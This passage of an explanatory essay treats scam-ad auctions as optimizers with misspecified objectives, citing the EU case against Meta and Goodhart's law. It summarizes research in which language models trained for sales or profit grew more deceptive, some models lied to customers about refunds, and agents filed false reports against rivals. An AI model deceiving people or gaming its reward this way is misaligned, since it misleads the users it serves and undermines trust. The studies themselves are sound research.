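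The Commission accuses Meta of neglecting methods that scammers use repeatedly and of failing to learn from experience. Meta had identified the risk, which remained largely unchanged over its first four annual assessments. The Commission also says Meta lacked adequate measures to detect fake accounts that post scam ads in bulk, often automatically, and gave users poor tools for reporting the scam ads they recognised.

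The Commission's suggested remedies include advertiser verification or another effective way to identify who is behind an ad. It also wants Meta to make it easy for users to report suspected scams in bulk, train and equip its human reviewers properly, and exchange warnings with trusted outsiders such as banks. Banks can see payments that platforms can't, so shared warnings could supply some of the information the ad auction lacks.

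Meta "firmly" rejected the findings, according to ABC News' *EU regulator calls on Meta to overhaul how it handles scam ads* (2026). Meta pointed to its advertiser verification and its removal of scam ads and 16 million scam-linked accounts. BEUC, the European consumer group, welcomed the findings but called for investigations of other large platforms. Meta can now examine the Commission's evidence and reply before any final decision.

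If the Commission confirms its view, it can fine Meta up to 6% of its worldwide annual revenue, or about $12 billion on 2025 figures. Meta's estimates, applied to the same year, suggest that verifying all advertisers worldwide would cost up to $11.6 billion in the first year and $9.6 billion a year after that. Even the maximum fine would therefore be less than the cost of two years of verification. But the Commission can only require changes in the EU, where verification would cost Meta much less than worldwide. The threat of a fine may be enough to make Meta verify its advertisers there, as it did in Taiwan, and Meta could again recoup part of the cost by showing the blocked ads in other countries.

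## What does this show about optimizers given the wrong objective?

An ad auction is an optimizer, since it searches many options for the one with the highest score. When that score leaves out something the designers or the public care about, the fault is called objective misspecification. An ad platform's score measures expected revenue, R. A fuller measure of what an ad slot is worth to everyone is

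W = R + G − L

where G is what advertisers gain after paying for the ad and L is what users lose by responding to it. The shoe auction gives these figures when F, the fake shop, makes its false claim.

| Per 1,000 impressions | Seller A wins | F wins |
|---|---|---|
| Platform's revenue (R) | $6 | $8 |
| Advertiser's gain (G) | $2 | $10 |
| Users' losses (L) | $0 | $18 |
| Total (W) | $8 | $0 |

An auction that maximizes R picks F, and one that maximizes W picks A. Many people wouldn't count a fraudster's $10 as a benefit, and without it F's total falls to −$10.

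### When the missing cost rises with revenue

Leaving out L doesn't always do much damage. Suppose the platform chooses from a pool of ads and shows the one that earns it the most. Revenue per 1,000 impressions is normally distributed across the pool, with an average of $5 and a standard deviation of $1, and the average ad costs users $1. For simplicity, the table leaves out advertisers' gains.

| Number of candidates | 1 | 10 | 100 | 1,000 |
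|---|---|---|---|---|
| Revenue from the winner | $5.00 | $6.54 | $7.51 | $8.24 |
| Revenue minus harm, if harm is unrelated to revenue | $4.00 | $5.54 | $6.51 | $7.24 |
| Revenue minus harm, if each extra $1 of revenue brings $2 of harm | $4.00 | $2.46 | $1.49 | $0.76 |

A wider search makes the result worse if harm rises by more than a dollar for each extra dollar of revenue. For example, F earns the platform $2 more than A but costs users $18 more. If harm is unrelated to revenue, the winner is no more harmful than the average ad, and a wider search is better for everyone. The platform's revenue figures look the same in both cases.

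Across all ads, the link between fraud and high bids may be weak, since most fraudsters on Bing bid no more than honest advertisers. But Bing's biggest fraudulent spenders paid tens of dollars a click. Because an auction sells only to the highest scorers, harmful advertisers can be common among the winners in a few lucrative product areas even if they are rare overall.

### Goodhart's law

The link between score and harm can also change once a platform starts using the score. In 1975, the economist Charles Goodhart observed, writing about monetary policy, that statistical patterns tend to break down when the authorities rely on them for control. Goodhart's law is now usually put more simply, as the claim that a measure stops being a good measure when it becomes a target. In 2018, David Manheim and Scott Garrabrant distinguished four ways this happens.

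| Variant | What goes wrong | Example from advertising |
|---|---|---|
| Regressional | The top score is partly luck | The winner is often an ad whose click rate the platform has overestimated |
| Extremal | The usual pattern fails at extreme values | A very high click rate comes from a fake "close" button |
| Causal | Raising the measure doesn't raise what it stood for | Ads placed where thumbs slip get more clicks but no more buyers |
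| Adversarial | Outsiders exploit the measure for their own ends | F promises 70% off because the auction rewards clicks |

The adversarial variant fits fraud best. F learns what the auction rewards and supplies it, so the ads on offer change in response to the score. More accurate predictions don't solve this, because F's clicks and payments are real. The optimizer can also be simple. The core of the ranking formula is a single multiplication, and fraudsters do much of the searching for ways to exploit it.

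### Theories of incomplete goals

In *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021) asked when optimizing an incomplete goal is harmful. In their model, a person cares about several features of the world but can tell a robot about only some of them. Resources are limited, so more of one feature eventually means less of another. The robot keeps improving the features it was told about for as long as it can.

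Their example is a content feed whose designers care about ad revenue, the quality of engagement, the diversity of content and the well-being of the community. Overall value is the sum of the four, and the sum of their squares can't exceed 100. The designers include only revenue and engagement quality in the system's objective. The starting values below are invented, and the others follow from the constraint.

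| | Start | Best balance | After full optimization |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ad revenue | 3 | 5 | 7.07 |
| Engagement quality | 3 | 5 | 7.07 |
| Content diversity | 6 | 5 | 0 |
| Community well-being | 6 | 5 | 0 |
| Total | 18 | 20 | 14.14 |

The total can rise at first, which makes the goal look well chosen, but it ends up lower than it began.

Their main theorem, which is much stronger, gives conditions under which optimizing any fixed, incomplete goal eventually leaves the person worse off by an arbitrarily large amount. It requires that pushing the world far enough in any direction leads to a state that is either impossible or undesirable, and that at least one feature the goal omits can fall far enough.

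Ad auctions meet some of these conditions. Giving a slot to F takes it from A, so there is a trade-off. But a victim's losses to a fake shoe shop are limited, and platforms change their goals and rules. Bing kept closing accounts and tightening its policies, and fraud stayed at about 1% of clicks on a typical day. The theorem therefore helps explain why optimizing a revenue score tends to lead to harm, but it can't be used to predict how much.

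Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell also treat revising the goal as a remedy. They prove that a person can keep gaining by regularly updating the goal to cover whichever features currently matter most, provided the robot wastes no resources and doesn't change the world faster than the person can react. Fraud often fails the second condition because it does harm faster than the platform can react. With a three-week wait for survey results, F had nearly 800 victims before the platform learned anything.

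A related mistake is to reward a step towards the goal as if it were the goal. *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (2025) has a main example in which even a small reward for reaching an intermediate stage can make it best for the agent to stay there and never finish. A click is a step towards a sale, and a sale is a step towards a satisfied customer. A platform that rewards clicks attracts clickbait, and one that rewards sales attracts shops that do nothing more for the customer once they have been paid.

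Economists found the same problem in contracts. Hadfield-Menell and the legal scholar Gillian Hadfield compared an AI system's goal to an incomplete contract, one that doesn't cover every situation. Contracts have gaps because people make mistakes, some promises are hard to enforce, and writing down every case would cost too much. When a contract doesn't cover a case, courts, customs and common sense help fill the gap. A salesperson told to maximize ad revenue would normally understand that this doesn't include selling to known thieves, but a formula contains only what its designers put in.

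The comparison is right about formulas but may overstate how reliably people fill the gaps in their instructions. Google's staff spent years helping Canadian pharmacies advertise drugs that the company knew they generally couldn't legally ship to Americans. People can fill such gaps, but they may not when doing so costs their employer money.

Bengt Holmström and Paul Milgrom showed in 1991 that when an employer can measure only part of a job, a bonus for that part draws effort away from the rest, so a flat wage can produce better work. Teachers paid by their pupils' test scores, for example, may spend less time on anything the test omits. Their argument depends on the tasks competing for the worker's time or attention, and on the worker doing some of the unmeasured work without a bonus.

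This describes Meta's Chinese agencies well. They earned commission on the ads they sold and nothing for turning a fraudster away, so they had good reason to spend their time selling. But it doesn't describe the auction, because software has no professional pride that could guide it once the incentive is removed. Weakening the incentive has no effect either, since F would still come first if the platform divided every auction score by ten.

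### Moloch's Bargain

Language models can also learn to mislead customers when their training rewards only sales. In *Moloch's Bargain*, El and Zou (2025) trained two small open models, Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B, to win over simulated audiences.

In the sales experiment, the model wrote pairs of pitches for 1,024 electronics products from Amazon. Twenty customers simulated by GPT-4o-mini chose the pitch they preferred in each pair, and El and Zou trained the model on the majority's choice. In a variant called text feedback, the model also learned to predict the customers' comments. They then tested the model on 1,024 new products. El and Zou ran similar experiments with campaign statements and social media posts, and used GPT-4o to compare each message with its source material.

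The models had instructions to stay truthful, but the training didn't reward truth. The simulated customers never received a product, so they couldn't be disappointed by one. As in F's case, the reward depended on how people responded to a claim, not on what they got.

The table gives the results for text feedback. The gain is the trained model's win rate against the untrained one, minus 50%.

| | Gain, in percentage points | Deceptive before training | Deceptive after training |
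|---|---|---|---|
| Sales, Qwen | 0.5 | 0.9% | 1.3% |
| Sales, Llama | 5.9 | 2.3% | 2.6% |
| Elections, Qwen | 3.0 | 5.7% | 7.2% |
| Elections, Llama | 4.9 | 5.1% | 6.4% |
| Social media, Qwen | 7.5 | 1.7% | 4.8% |
| Social media, Llama | 2.4 | 7.8% | 5.5% |

Deception rose in five of the six cases. In one of them, the untrained model's pitch for a watch case didn't mention the material, while the trained model called the watch case silicone, a claim the product description did not support.

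The abstract makes the sales result look stronger than it is by pairing a 6.3% increase in sales with a 14.0% rise in deceptive marketing, although the two figures come from different training methods. The method that increased sales by 6.3% raised deceptive marketing by only 5.7%. The 14.0% rise was from about 23 misleading pitches to about 27. When GPT-4o checked the untrained model's pitches three times, its count ranged from 18 to 26, so a difference of four could easily be noise. The clearest result is for Qwen's social media posts, where the number containing disinformation rose from about 17 to 49.

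El and Zou repeated the experiments with simulated people described by age, income and other demographic facts instead of biographies. Misleading sales pitches and populist rhetoric increased again. Election disinformation was unchanged on average, and encouragement of unsafe behaviour fell slightly.

Real people also preferred the trained Llama model's sales pitches, choosing them in 520 of 925 comparisons, or 56%. If GPT-4o caught nearly all the misleading pitches, they made up 2.6% of the total. Winning with all of them instead of half would have added only 1.3 points to the win rate, so most of the improvement must have come from pitches that were more persuasive without being false. This is hopeful, because it suggests that a seller could remove the false claims and keep most of the gain.

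The news article *Training For Engagement Can Degrade Alignment* calls the small number of simulated personas a significant limitation. El and Zou acknowledge that real users might know enough to punish invented claims. That is plausible for a wrong death toll in a news post, one of their examples, but less plausible for a fake shoe shop, whose customers find out only after they have paid.

### Do profit-trained models always lie?

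*Used Car Salesbots?* (Miceli-Barone, Belle and Cohen, 2026), an independent experiment, found a larger effect in bargaining. It had language models haggle over groceries and other cheap goods, and trained Qwen3-8B to maximize its own profit. Another model rated honesty from 0 to 4. Training the buyer moved the price in its favour by 45% of the total gain available from the deal and lowered its honesty by 0.35 points. Training the seller lowered its honesty by up to 0.72 points. In one version, the average price rose above the most the buyer should have been willing to pay, so the buyer lost money on average.

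When a single model learned both roles by playing against itself, it closed fewer deals, and total gains fell by up to 14% of what was available. Nothing in the training rewarded deception. But the trained sellers gained mainly by making aggressive offers, and they still got higher prices when the researchers removed the messages, so the profit didn't always come from dishonesty. The researchers trained only one small model.

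*KnownLieBench*, a test of customer-service agents, gives some evidence that models don't always lie when they have an incentive to. The test first checks that a model can correctly identify what a customer is owed, such as a refund. The model is then told that the company would prefer not to pay, but it is never told to lie. According to *Knowledge-Verified Emergent Deception in LLM Agents Under Conflicting Incentives* (2026), GPT-5.5 never lied and Claude Opus 4.8 almost never did, while DeepSeek-V4-Pro lied in more than half of the cases. Training small open models to favour the company didn't significantly increase lying, and training them for honesty reduced it.

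A commercial incentive doesn't always make a model deceptive. The effect depends on the model's earlier training, the size of the reward, and whether lying helps to earn it. In *Evolving Deception* (2026), bidding agents lied more when explicitly permitted to deceive, but they didn't win more often. A ranking formula has no earlier training in honesty, which is one reason not to treat language models and ad auctions as interchangeable examples.

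### Ads in AI assistants

AI assistants now carry ads too. As of May 2026, ChatGPT could show some users labelled ads below its answers, according to *Generative AI Advertising as a Problem of Trustworthy Commercial Intervention* (2026). Google's AI Overviews and Microsoft's Copilot drew ads from advertisers' existing campaigns, without separate bidding for the AI product. If F has a campaign with Google, its ad may therefore reach people in an AI answer without F doing anything new.

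*LLM-Auction* (2025) proposes letting advertisers' bids influence the language model's answer itself. Training would reward the model for the value of the ads and penalize it for breaking rules about how ads appear and for drifting too far from the original model. These penalties could keep the answer readable and the ads in their proper place, but neither measures whether the advertiser delivers what it sells.

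Software can also act for the advertiser. *LBM* (Li, Cai and Lyu, 2026) uses a language model's reasoning to improve automated bids. If shoppers use AI agents too, El and Zou expect sellers to optimize their pitches for the agents instead of people. An agent could check how old a shop is before paying, which would hurt F. But in the bargaining experiments, off-the-shelf models tended to accept claims they couldn't verify, and F would need to fool only the few agents that many shoppers use.

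Assistant companies and publishers also have to agree on who shows whose ads. *Towards an Agent-First Web* (2026) describes a three-way conflict: publishers want assistants to pass on their ads, assistant companies have little reason to show ads that earn them nothing, and users would prefer to see none. One suggested solution is for publishers to share the revenue with assistant companies. That would give the companies a reason to show the ads, but they would also receive a share of whatever F pays.

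### How each repair becomes a target

The most direct repair is to subtract expected harm from the score, as Abrams and Schwarz proposed. The platform then has to estimate the harm, and F can attack the estimate. Suppose the platform relies on complaints, and F posts each victim a $2 keyring with a tracking number, which delays or prevents four complaints out of five. This costs F $0.75 per 1,000 impressions and cuts the measured harm from $18 to $3.60. F's score becomes

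$18 − $0.75 − $3.60 = $13.65

and it still beats A's $8. With accurate estimates, its score would have been below zero.

Dishonest competitors can also distort the measure by filing false complaints. In *Norm Enforcement for AI Agents*, Ye and Steinhardt (2026) simulated marketing agents that competed for attention under rules adapted from Meta's ad policies. In the simplest version, a single report removed an agent. Models fine-tuned on bad advice and insecure code filed false reports against their rivals, although nobody had trained or told them to, and honest agents were removed almost as fast as dishonest ones. Tracking each agent's reliability and increasing the penalties for repeated false reports made the system harder to abuse.

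Advertisers cannot get around a hard constraint, such as a rule that only approved advertisers may bid, by bidding more. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove that if a robot leaves unchanged every feature omitted from its objective, its measured gains are real. They add that this is hard to achieve when the omitted features are numerous and unknown. In practice, some fraudsters pass the approval test, and the auction then picks the highest scorer among everyone who passed.

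Suppose one advertiser in ten is fraudulent, and a check stops 95% of the fraudsters and 5% of the honest sellers. Only about 0.6% of the advertisers who pass are fraudulent. But if a fraudster always outscores honest rivals, a fraudster wins about 6% of auctions with ten approved advertisers and 44% of auctions with 100. The share of fraudulent ads people see can therefore be much higher than the share of fraudsters among approved advertisers.

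Waiting for outcomes, such as refunds after 60 days, makes the measure more accurate, but a fraudster who knows the waiting period can behave well until it ends. The operator of an investment scam can pay small withdrawals promptly for two months and then disappear with the larger deposits. A platform could limit how many impressions a new advertiser may buy until the results come in, which would cap the number of victims per account. Fraudsters would respond by opening more accounts, so the limit works only if new identities are expensive.

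Outside auditors are harder to fool because they can buy the product. If F can't tell auditors from other customers, its only sure way to pass is to send everyone the shoes. F will therefore try to identify the auditors, for instance by their addresses or payment cards. The platform can also game an audit, much as Meta did with ad-library searches in Japan. Parker and colleagues base their penalties on random audits, and keeping the auditors' choice of ads secret would matter as much as the size of the penalty.

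These repairs differ mainly in how much a fraudster must spend to fake the evidence. A keyring costs $2, whereas a pair of shoes costs $40. Combining repairs makes cheating harder, because F would need a new identity for each account, an answer to early complaints and a way to spot test buyers.

### Whose objective is wrong?

A serious objection to using ad fraud as an example of a misspecified objective is that the objective may be exactly what the company wants. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell allow the goals that count to be those of a user, a designer or a company. If the goals are Meta's, and Meta wants revenue, then nothing is missing from R. The software works as intended, and the conflict is between the company and the public. The victims' losses are then an ordinary externality, for which the usual remedies are liability, taxes and regulation rather than better-designed software.

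Much of the evidence supports this view, including the document in which Meta weighed scam revenue against the likely fines. Google and Meta could both have changed the formula or the rules around it.

But a company's auction can also work against the company's own interests. With the false claim in its ad, F is worth keeping only if each victim costs the platform less than about $5.33 in later revenue. If the loss is larger, a score based on immediate revenue picks the wrong ad even for shareholders. Otherwise it picks the ad that is best for shareholders, and only the public loses. Whether the software is misaligned with the company therefore depends on how much later revenue each victim costs, which outsiders don't know and platforms may not have measured well.

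When F pays with a stolen card, the auction still ranks F first, which plainly hurts the platform. Platforms have worked hard to fix this, but they have been slower to deal with fraudsters who pay their bills, even though the same ranking formula causes both problems. Payment fraud is easier to detect, which explains some of the difference. The rest is hard to explain unless platforms gave more weight to their own losses than to their users' losses.

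When fines under Taiwan's law threatened to exceed Meta's profits there, the company quickly verified its advertisers, so it hadn't lacked the ability to do so before. Yet in Meta's own tests, verification cut scam ads by at most 29% in the short term. Changing the company's incentives was necessary, but it didn't give the software a way to identify the remaining fraudulent advertisers.

The analogy is also limited because an ad auction does not plan ahead, hide what it is doing or resist correction, which are behaviours that often concern researchers who worry about advanced AI. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's remedy of regular revision depends on the robot not interfering when people change its goal. An ad auction meets that condition, since its owners can rewrite the formula whenever they like. When Meta left known problems in place, the resistance came from managers protecting revenue.
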